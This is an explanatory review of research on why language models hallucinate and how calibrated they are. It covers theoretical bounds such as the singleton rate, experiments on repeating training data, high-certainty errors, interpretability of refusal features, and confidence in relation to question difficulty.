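When trained on Alpaca, CALM had a lower ECE than a temperature fitted on Alpaca for three models: 0.105 for Llama, 0.038 for Vicuna and 0.082 for Mistral. For OLMo, CALM's ECE was 0.088, which was higher than the temperature's. CALM also lowered Mistral's accuracy by 8.2 points and Llama's by 2.4, whereas temperature scaling left accuracy unchanged. When the training data matched the test data, the fitted temperature beat CALM on all four models. Changing the training is therefore most attractive when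 a developer has no labelled questions like the ones users will ask.

Simpler restraints on confidence were less reliable. With matched data, label smoothing reduced OLMo's expected calibration error to 0.051 and raised its accuracy to 62.1%, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy to 53.5%. It also lowered every model's score on a separate set of five language tests by 13 to 16 points. When the researchers trained on one set of open-ended trivia questions and tested on another, label smoothing failed badly, and Vicuna's calibration error was 1.0, the worst possible score.

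### How far the argument applies to language models

The margin argument fits pretraining poorly. "The weather today is" can continue in many ways, so no set of weights can predict every next token with certainty, and log loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities. Developers also usually stop pretraining before the loss on new text starts to rise. Soudry and colleagues say that their result is specific to plain gradient descent, and that adaptive methods such as Adam, which are standard for language models, have a different inductive bias.

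Fine-tuning for several epochs on a small set of questions is much closer to the image experiments. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four models for five epochs on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with a penalty for being too certain. Accuracy on similar questions rose by 7 to 10 points, but expected calibration error (ECE) ended between 0.21 and 0.27. Vicuna's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 53.4%, while its ECE rose from about 0.06 to 0.25. Chen and colleagues' confidence-limiting loss lowered accuracy on a single attempt, although it helped over many attempts. In this kind of training, accuracy and overconfidence can rise together, and fitting a temperature on similar questions is a sensible remedy.

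In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward for correct answers pushes the model toward certainty both in answers it strongly favours and in those it only weakly favours. The same training that raises confidence therefore erases the differences in confidence between questions, as label smoothing did in image classifiers. If a model ends up 99.9% confident on two questions with two options each, any temperature that lowers its confidence will lower both to the same number. Correcting the confidence afterwards works only if training stops while the model's probabilities still distinguish the two questions.

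When a model generates free text, changing the temperature can also change the answer, unless the developer keeps the answer fixed and rescales only the confidence shown beside it. That rescaling doesn't remove phrases like "I'm certain" from the answer.

The advice to correct confidence afterwards therefore applies best to a model with one narrow task and labelled examples. A general assistant may get medical, legal and history questions within a few minutes, and each kind may need a different temperature.

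## Why a calibrated text predictor invents facts

A base model can have accurate confidence in its answers and still state one falsehood after another. This happens when the training text gives no clue to the answer, as with a private person's birthday.

Suppose such people are equally likely to have been born on any of 365 dates, and text about them always gives a birthday. A model asked for many of their birthdays could respond in three ways.

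| Response | False replies | Confidence in the date | Error in generative calibration | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, with equal probability | 99.7% | 0.3%, which is accurate | 0 | 5.9 |
| One date, with certainty | 99.7% | 100%, far too high | 0.997 | infinite |
| "I don't know" | 0% | no date given | 1 | infinite |

The fourth column compares two figures for the replies to which the model gives a probability above 1/364: their share of the model's output and their share of real text.

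When a model can't determine a date, log loss favours spreading the probability evenly across the possible dates. If one date has even slightly more probability than the others, sharpening can move all the probability to it, which makes the model overconfident without making that date more likely to be right. Abstaining avoids the falsehoods, but the model then writes something that text of this kind never contains.

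Truthfulness therefore conflicts with generative calibration, but not with calibrated confidence, which doesn't require the model to name a date. A model can answer "I don't know" and still give the correct figure of 0.3% if someone asks how likely 3 July is.

### How one-off facts set a minimum

Kalai and Vempala proved a general version of this result for a model that writes without a prompt. They call a plausible piece of information a factoid, whether it is true or false, and make four assumptions:

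1. Each document contains at most one factoid.
2. The training documents are independent samples from a fixed source, and everything in them is true.
3. False factoids vastly outnumber true ones.
4. The training data give no help in telling unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. Every factoid missing from the data is equally likely to be true, and has the same expected frequency in future text.

Their definition of calibration groups together factoids to which the model assigns the same probability. The model is calibrated if the total probability it assigns to each group equals that group's share of real text. To measure miscalibration, they construct a second distribution by dividing each group's share of real text evenly among its factoids. Miscalibration is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and this distribution assign to any set of factoids.

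With at least 99% probability, a model trained on n documents then satisfies

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{true factoids}}{\text{false factoids}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

The last two terms are small when falsehoods are plentiful and the training set is large.

The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from the training data. If you remove one training document at random, the chance that its fact appears in none of the others is exactly the singleton rate, so a new document should state an unseen fact about equally often. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which builds on an idea of Alan Turing's.

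A calibrated model then gives unseen factoids roughly that much probability in total. This holds even when a group mixes seen and unseen factoids, because the unseen ones are far more numerous and receive most of the group's probability. Almost all unseen factoids are false, and the model has no basis for picking out the true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

For example, if 200 of 1,000 training statements about people's birthdays give a birthday that appears only once, about 20% of new statements will give a birthday that isn't in the training data. A calibrated model will also produce such birthdays about 20% of the time, and nearly all of them will be wrong. The errors don't have to be about the people in those 200 statements, since the model may have memorized their birthdays. The 200 statements only indicate how many other people are missing from the training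 data.

Kalai and Vempala also show that the minimum can't be much higher. They describe a learner that spreads probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over unseen factoids, and the rest evenly over the facts it has seen. It is nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most the singleton rate. It would be a terrible language model, but it proves that calibration alone doesn't require a higher rate.

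The bound applies separately to each kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine posts about what someone ate for lunch, where and why. If half of these posts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. More training text may not help, because in many natural collections the fraction of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows.

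### From writing to judging

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues connects writing to an easier task, which is judging whether a given string is valid. Half the test strings come from the training distribution, which they again assume to be free of errors. The other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The language model serves as the judge by accepting any string to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid strings, then

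$$\text{error rate when writing} \ge 2\times(\text{error rate when judging})-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where δ is the error in generative calibration at the threshold 1/|E|. The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately.

- **Accepting an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The judge accepts it only if the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
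- **Rejecting a valid string.** A valid string's share of the test is half its share of the training text. If the rejected strings make up a share b of the training text, the model must write rejected strings with total probability at least b − δ. Each has probability at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones add up to at most |V|/|E|. The rest of that probability goes to errors.

Adding the two parts gives the formula.

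The same formula holds with prompts if |V| and |E| count the valid replies and errors for each prompt. In the birthday example, each person has one valid date and 364 errors. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives every date 1/365, below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects everything and is wrong on half the test. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%, which matches the model's actual error rate.

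The version in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses this link to extend the singleton bound to prompts and abstention. Each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. The training text gives that answer some of the time and "I don't know" the rest of the time. With N training examples, and again with at least 99% probability,

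$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{singleton rate}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where |E| is now the smallest number of errors for any prompt.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The 20% figure leaves out the formula's smaller terms. With those included and the miscalibration term δ set to 0, the minimum is 18.0% for 100 million training examples and 7.7% for a million. These rates also apply only if users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Someone who asks only about obscure people should expect many more errors.

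The learner has no information about answers missing from its data, so the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* can treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. The judge's expected error on these questions is therefore one half, no matter how it handles a particular reply.

The supplement also describes a calibrated learner that comes close to the minimum. It memorizes every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains at exactly the rate found in the training text and otherwise guesses at random.

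Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because this learner copies how often writers abstained, regardless of whether its own training data contained the answer. If text about a certain person says the birthday is unknown 30% of the time, the learner abstains 30% of the time and invents a date the other 70%.

### Why truthful models "should be poorly calibrated"

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models, meaning those trained further to be helpful and truthful, "should be poorly calibrated". They mean generative calibration. Rearranging the singleton bound gives

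$$\delta \ge \text{singleton rate}-\text{error rate}-\text{the smaller terms}$$

If the singleton rate is 20% and the model never makes an error, its miscalibration δ must be about 0.2. Abstaining on unknown birthdays causes this miscalibration because it moves probability from dates to "I don't know".

The remark doesn't justify overconfidence. A model that abstains when it should can have perfect confidence calibration, both in its probabilities and in what it tells users. Miscalibration also doesn't guarantee fewer falsehoods, as the model that always gives the same date shows. When singletons are common, the theorem rules out only a model that is both generatively calibrated and free of errors.

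GPT-4's loss of calibration in post-training isn't direct evidence for the theorem. Kalai and Vempala say their theory would suggest such a loss, but they also note that the GPT-4 result concerns multiple-choice answers, not generative calibration.

Whether miscalibration helps depends on where it moves probability. Suppose a model gives 800 memorized birthdays a probability of 0.1% each, and divides the remaining 20% evenly among all 365 dates for each of 200 other people. If it writes birthdays without a prompt, sharpening these probabilities by squaring and rescaling them cuts the share of its statements that it has not seen before from 20% to less than 0.1%, because nearly all the probability moves to the memorized birthdays. If a user asks about one of the other 200 people, sharpening makes no difference, because all 365 dates are equally likely.

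### Repeating some of the training data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how singletons, miscalibration and hallucination are related in models whose training data they controlled. They trained their simplest models, bigram models that predict each item from the one before, on film records that each listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate by using Pareto distributions to set how often each record appeared, so that a few records were very common and most were rare.

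As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so a hallucination rate below the singleton rate is consistent with the theorem.

They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by counting some training records twice. Repeating 312 records, about 6% of the data, halved hallucination in some cases, and the effect was largest when the singleton rate was high. Repeating every record has no effect, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

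Repetition can help a model reproduce complete records more often and mix parts of different records less often. A six-part record has five links between neighbouring items. If each link has one equally common alternative from another record, a model starting from the first item reproduces the whole record with probability (1/2)⁵, or 3%. Counting the record twice raises the probability of each link to 2/3 and that of the whole record to 13%.

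Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned two T5 and two GPT-2 models, which are small by current standards, on 10,000 invented biographies. In one test with T5-Small, 27.65% of the biographies were singletons. For the last third of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, and hallucination fell by roughly 40%.

Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in free writing, where the model can choose which facts to state, and accuracy on prompts that required a specific fact, such as a person's name followed by "'s birthday is". Repetition reduced hallucination, but accuracy stayed near its level when the repetition began, whereas it kept improving slowly without repetition.

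Repeating facts in training may also make a model bring them up too often. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data to help models generalize, and Miao and Kearns didn't test whether repetition harms tasks that require a rule, such as arithmetic. The largest reductions they report, up to 62%, required 2.5 times the usual computation.

The best time to repeat examples also depended on the type of model. Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models. Early repetition reduced hallucination by 8% to 10% in GPT-2 and left the final rate unchanged in T5. Repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the four models. These results suggest that the actual hallucination rate can rise even though more miscalibration lowers the theoretical minimum.

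### Objections to the theorem

The calibration condition is weak. A model that gives everything the same probability satisfies it, though almost everything that model produces is false. The lower bound still applies to better models, because the theorem covers all calibrated models. But calibration can't explain a model's actual hallucination rate. With a singleton rate of 20%, calibrated models could hallucinate anywhere from about 20% of the time to almost always.

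How closely real base models meet the condition is also uncertain. The log-loss argument predicts a small δ, and Kalai and colleagues note that an auditor could estimate it by comparing training samples with the model's own output, but the evidence they cite is again GPT-4's multiple-choice results. Kalai and Vempala's measure of miscalibration takes too much computation for many models. If miscalibration were as large as the singleton rate, the bound would not guarantee any errors.

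A second objection is that real facts are rarely arbitrary. If a person's name makes one of two nationalities 90% likely, a calibrated model will give the right nationality 82% of the time for people it has never read about (0.9² + 0.1²). Kalai and Vempala allow for some pattern by letting an unseen factoid be up to r times as likely as average, which multiplies the third term of their bound by r. Strong patterns make r so large that the bound is useless. They also acknowledge that documents with several facts might lead to less hallucination than their model predicts.

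The theorem also leaves many false statements unexplained. Book and article references usually appear several times in the training text, on authors' websites and in indexes, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be poor representation, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

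A poor model can make errors whether or not it is calibrated. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it must give "her mind" the same probability after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". If both beginnings are equally common and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model will be wrong half the time whatever probabilities it uses.

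The third objection, that a model can avoid the bound by abstaining, is correct, and Kalai and colleagues make the same point. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, although tests that reward guessing discourage abstention.

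### When hallucination must occur

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that, even if a calibrated model must hallucinate, giving up calibration helps only when the model also stops producing statements that are missing from its training data. They call the total probability of such statements the innovation rate.

They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that truths are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Every training statement is true, so a model that hallucinates must be innovating. Conversely, let K be the maximum number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones. Any particular unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|, so an innovating model hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. On average,

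$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{innovation rate}\times\left(1-\frac{K}{|U|}\right)$$

If there are 3,000 possible truths and a million unseen statements, a model that produces unseen statements 20% of the time hallucinates at least 19.9% of the time on average. Das and Srivastava also prove that the hallucination rate is at least 18.8% with 95% probability.

A model can't avoid inventing facts by rearranging its probabilities among unseen statements. If it spreads them over many statements, most of those are false, and if it concentrates them on one, that one is almost certainly false. This is true whether or not the model is calibrated, so always giving the same birthday doesn't help. Answering "I don't know" does help, provided that it counts as a statement from the training data.

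Without the assumption about future frequencies, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training set grows, which leaves open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound removes this loophole because it depends on the innovation rate and not directly on the amount of training data. But when they restate the bound in terms of the share of facts missing from the data, they divide that share by at least K + 1, which leaves almost nothing of it when there are 3,000 possible truths.

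Das and Srivastava's near-characterization depends heavily on the premise that unseen truths are indistinguishable from unseen falsehoods. Arithmetic is an exception, because a model that has learned the rules can recognize a true statement even if it has never appeared in print. Das and Srivastava accept that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucination while innovation continues. They also apply their argument to systems that look up documents, which have more text to draw on but can still hallucinate when they go beyond what they have retrieved.

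The experiments were limited to models trained on 2,350 customer reviews that predict each word from the previous one to six words. The innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate, but human or AI judges counted a text as a hallucination if they didn't consider it a plausible review, so the test measured incoherence more than false claims.

### Truthfulness against breadth

A model can avoid all errors by repeating one safe sentence, but a useful model also needs breadth, the ability to produce a wide range of valid text. Researchers study this trade-off with a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An adversary chooses a language from a known collection, where each language is an infinite set of valid strings. The adversary then reveals the chosen language's strings one at a time, in any order. After each one, a generator must produce a valid string that hasn't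 appeared yet. The generator succeeds if it eventually stops making errors.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can always succeed if the candidate languages can be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one, but their method may eventually produce only a very narrow part of the language.

For example, suppose the valid strings are either all integers or all integers from some unknown minimum upward. If −50 is the lowest example so far, the generator can safely produce anything above it, but any lower number might be invalid. A generator that never goes below the lowest example makes no errors, but if there is no minimum, it will always exclude infinitely many valid numbers.

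Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that for most interesting collections of languages, no generator that writes token by token can eventually produce every unseen valid string and no invalid ones. If one could, a learner could identify the language the adversary had chosen by checking which strings the generator can produce. Gold and Angluin had already shown that identifying the language from valid examples alone is impossible for most such collections. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of valid strings doesn't help if it must eventually settle on a fixed set of outputs.

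This theorem does not assume calibration, but it counts any chance of an invalid string, however small, as a failure. A model that hallucinates once in a billion replies would fail, though few users would notice. The singleton bound is more informative about practical error rates because it concerns how often errors occur.

Partial breadth is often possible. According to Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, a generator that eventually stops making errors can still cover half of the valid strings, counted along a ranked list. Half is the best possible guarantee because the adversary can reveal the other half before the generator produces them.

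A generator can cover a language well overall but leave large gaps, such as a neglected topic or style, so Kleinberg and Wei also measure coverage within every sufficiently large region of the language. For some collections of candidate languages, the best guarantee by this measure is zero. One generator can achieve the best possible local coverage for every candidate language if the strings lie along a line. But when strings have two or more coordinates, like the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text, better coverage of one candidate language can require worse coverage of another.

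Allowing some errors doesn't always let a generator cover more of the valid strings. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies collections of languages too large to put in a numbered list. For every error rate above zero, it constructs a collection that a generator can generate from at that rate but at no lower one. For another collection, a generator can eventually stop making errors but can't guarantee covering more than a vanishing share of the valid strings, and allowing errors at any rate doesn't improve that guarantee.

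Examples of invalid strings help much more. In the whole-number game, a generator that also sees numbers labelled invalid can assume there is no minimum until the first one appears, then use the labels to find the minimum. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with both kinds of example, a generator can eventually combine full breadth with no errors for any collection that can be put in a numbered list. They suggest that post-training could reduce hallucination without losing breadth, because feedback on bad replies supplies examples of invalid strings. But their proof assumes an endless supply of labelled strings, and feedback that one person's birthday is wrong doesn't help a model work out the next person's.

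## False answers the model itself rates as near certain

Some confident falsehoods are low-probability guesses worded without doubt, like the invented birthdays. Others are wrong answers the model rates as near certain, like Sydney as the capital of Australia. The two can look the same to the user.

Many methods for catching hallucinations look for uncertainty, often by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, giving 700 right answers and 50 wrong ones with probability 0.97 each, and 250 wrong guesses with probability 0.1 each. If a developer shows an answer only when five samples agree, this removes almost all the guesses and lowers the error rate from 30% to 6.7%. Requiring more samples to agree doesn't lower it further, because the 50 high-certainty errors pass the check exactly as often as the right answers do.

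### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may be certain of a falsehood simply because it learned the falsehood. To set such cases aside, Simhi and colleagues looked only at questions that a model could also answer correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the search with more varied prompts. Both studies had three steps:

1. The model answered each question six times, once greedily and five times at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers matched the reference answer, the researchers treated the model as knowing it.
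2. They asked the question again in a different setting and collected the wrong answers.
3. They measured the model's certainty in each wrong answer.

In *HACK*, three base models with seven to nine billion parameters passed the knowledge test on about two thirds of TriviaQA questions and about a third of Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. The test is fairly lenient, because sampling at a temperature of 0.5 somewhat understates a model's uncertainty. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, where each is a single token, still passes 74% of the time.

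Most of the new settings were harmless. In one, a child asks for help with a big school project. In another, a weak student named Bob only needs to pass a test, and the prompt contains deliberate typos. *HACK* added ordinary requests for help and instructions to be truthful, and even these caused errors. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate answers.

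Across these settings, the models wrongly answered 4% to 6% of the TriviaQA questions they could otherwise answer correctly, and 7% to 14% of such questions in Natural Questions. The wording may not be the only cause, because the new prompts contained one worked example instead of three.

To test whether the model really had the knowledge, the researchers also shifted its internal activity away from its typical state on wrong answers and toward its typical state on right ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had failed all six times. The shift contains no facts about any particular question, so the gap supports the distinction between the two groups, although most errors on known questions remained.

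### How many of these errors are high-certainty

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were high-certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. The table shows the percentages for Mistral 7B. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across repeated samples.

| Measure of certainty | Base model, TriviaQA | Base model, Natural Questions | Instruction-tuned, TriviaQA | Instruction-tuned, Natural Questions |
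|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 17.6 | 39.6 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 18.1 | 42.1 | 21.8 | 27.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2 | 20.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 |

These are shares of a small group of wrong answers. Under realistic prompts, the base model gave wrong answers to about 9% of the Natural Questions it knew, so it made high-certainty errors on roughly 2% to 4% of the questions it knew. The figures also leave out every falsehood that the model gives consistently, because the model fails the knowledge test on those questions.

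For the base model on Natural Questions, the two first-token measures found about twice as many high-certainty errors as semantic entropy did. This may be because different answers can share a first token, as "John Keats" and "John Milton" do, so a model can be sure of the first token while still unsure of the answer.

The result also depends on where "certain" begins. The researchers treated every answer above a threshold as right and every answer below it as wrong, and chose the threshold with the fewest mistakes. That choice depends on how many right answers enter the calculation. Suppose there are 100 errors and two possible thresholds:

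| Threshold | Errors above it | Right answers below it | Mistakes with 100 right answers | Mistakes with 1,000 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 50 | 95 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 25% | 40 | 265 |

With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 0.8 is the better threshold, and 15% of the errors are high-certainty. With ten right answers for every error, 0.5 is better, and 45% of the errors are high-certainty. Both studies used equal numbers of right and wrong answers because the natural ratio had produced lower thresholds and more high-certainty errors.

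Even so, the threshold can be far below certainty. For the base version of Mistral with the child's prompt, it was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. The instruction-tuned version gives stronger evidence, since about 20% of its errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

High-certainty errors also tend to recur when the prompt is reworded. On Natural Questions, the overlap between the high-certainty errors from two groups of prompts averaged 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. *HACK* concludes that these errors aren't noise. The overlap doesn't require a separate mechanism, because it would also appear if some questions tend to produce more certain answers than others.

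In the earlier study, methods based on uncertainty missed many of these errors, and comparing samples did worst. Some misses were inevitable because the researchers had chosen errors the model was certain about. *HACK* found that prompts meant to make the model more careful did even worse. A simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity did better, and training it on extra high-certainty errors helped a little more.

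### A right answer that the model doesn't choose

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the right answer inside models that had failed to choose it. They asked each of eight models, with one to eight billion parameters, 500 factual questions. A model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and the output of the last layer determines the next token. Ruscio and Thompson converted the output of the middle layers into token scores as if it were the final output, a technique called the logit lens. They counted the right answer as readable if its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other birthplaces.

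By this test, the right answer was readable in 23% to 42% of failures, compared with 11% for a random pick among nine candidates. A separately trained reader found the right answer in 27% to 31% of failures, and in 10% to 15% when the researchers trained it on random labels. However, all three of their real readers agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. To count as readable, the right answer only has to rank above the comparison answers, which need not include the wrong answer the model gave.

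Ruscio and Thompson then raised the final score of the right first token by giving it the level of support typical of successful answers. This made the token rank first in 83% to 92% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 31% to 38%. The edit can't be used as a fix because it requires knowing the right answer. Among failures in which the right token trailed by a similar margin, those with readable answers recovered less often in all eight models.

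Better evidence of unused knowledge comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. Ruscio and Thompson copied the model's internal state from the correct run into the incorrect one, about three quarters of the way through the network. This produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. There were only 18 to 45 such pairs per model. They also didn't sort failures by certainty, so their results are about unused knowledge in general, not high-certainty errors.

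### When a common association overrides a known fact

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested newer models on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one out. The models had to choose between the two names without searching the web. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately to see whether the models knew them.

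| Model and reasoning effort | Wrong choices overall | Wrong choices when it knew both facts | Wrong choices when it missed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
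| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 2.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.2% | 37.2% |

Including both scientists' profiles in the prompt helped every model. Six of the eight settings then produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini helped write the questions, so its scores may not be comparable with the others.

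Hu, Tong and colleagues explain the errors as a contest between associations learned in pretraining. In simplified form, the odds of a wrong answer are

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{\text{weight of the misleading association}}{\text{weight of the relevant one}}\times\frac{\text{evidence for wrong}}{\text{evidence for right}}$$

If a misleading association has 50 times the weight of the correct one, and the prompt favours the right answer by ten to one, the wrong answer still has a probability of 83%. In one example, the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, as people usually do for such a short distance, although the car has to be there.

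Their main theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two associations at all. It therefore shows what follows if a model ignores the deciding evidence, but not why a model would ignore it. An extension allows the evidence to have a limited effect. The researchers couldn't measure how often each association appeared in the training data, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

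Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the rest. The researchers therefore ruled out a simple preference for famous people. They suspect more specific associations, such as one between a scientist and a particular prize.

These errors were also hard to detect from the model's uncertainty. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53 and another method that compares samples had 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Checking the answers against full profiles of both scientists raised the AUROC to 0.99.

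### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

A model can also answer a question it should decline because it recognizes the name in it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku using features, which are patterns of internal activity that can be matched to a recognizable concept.

One group of features promotes the reply that the model can't answer, and the researchers found that these features are active by default whenever a user asks something. The model doesn't recognize the name Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it apologizes and declines. If the question is about Michael Jordan instead, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball".

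The researchers tested the mechanism by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Michael Jordan, its replies sometimes suggested uncertainty.

This process fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. It said it couldn't confidently name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. In Karpathy's case, some of the features for familiar people and known answers were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer.

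In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found directions in a model's internal activity that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. By changing activity along these directions, they could make the model refuse questions about familiar people or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic's explanation is incomplete. The researchers needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. The mechanism also explains why a model answers, but not how certain it is. A random sport is probably a low-probability guess, but the model could assign much more probability to a famous paper in the right field.

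A model that knows more facts may still be nearly certain of false answers. *Position: Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) argues that most gains in factual accuracy have come from models storing more facts rather than getting better at recognizing which facts they lack.

### Too confident on hard questions, too doubtful on easy ones

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that language models show the same pattern, but that their confidence changes less with difficulty than people's does.

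In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy in 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, following an analysis plan registered in advance. Across their question sets, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. Most models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

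These subjects differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also created LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model is told a person's sex and an age they have reached. It guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability for any guess. With a margin of one year, stated confidence averaged 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

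Between these two extremes, stated confidence rose by 0.56 points for each point of actual probability. A straight line through the two extremes crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 66%. Michael and colleagues explain the effect as regression to the mean, with confidence varying less than accuracy because it is a noisy signal of accuracy.

A model can show the hard-easy effect and still be calibrated overall. A model that always states its average accuracy, like the one in the earlier ten-answer example, is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The effect is a clearer failure on LifeEval because each question's difficulty is evident from the question itself.

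The five models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models. The reasoning models' stated confidence averaged 53.5%, and the actual probability averaged 54.2%. For the chat models, the averages were 66.5% and 52.8%. Each ten-point increase in difficulty raised overconfidence by about 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 in the chat models.

The law school results are less secure because they cover only the 86 of 230 questions that every model answered in a usable form. The hard-easy effect also differs from high-certainty error, because on the hardest LifeEval questions the models expressed considerable doubt, though less than their error rate warranted.

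### Which errors sharpening entrenches

Sharpening entrenches an error whenever the model's most likely answer is false, as can happen with common misconceptions. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.97 as Australia's capital and Canberra 0.03. In 64 samples, it has an 86% chance of giving the right answer at least once, so training that rewards correct answers could still reinforce it. Sharpening with a = 4 reduces that chance to about 0.006%.

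When a prompt is misleading, the model's most likely answer may be right in one wording and wrong in another, so whether sharpening helps or harms depends on the wording. Rewording the question is therefore a better check than taking more samples from the same prompt. In *HACK*, the high-certainty errors from different groups of prompts overlapped only partly, so a new wording will often produce a different answer or lower certainty.

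A model's difficulty ratings are a poor guide to where this check is needed. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding a red herring to graduate economics exam questions lowered scores most on problems the models had rated as easy. This may be partly because a red herring can't lower the score on a problem that a model already fails.

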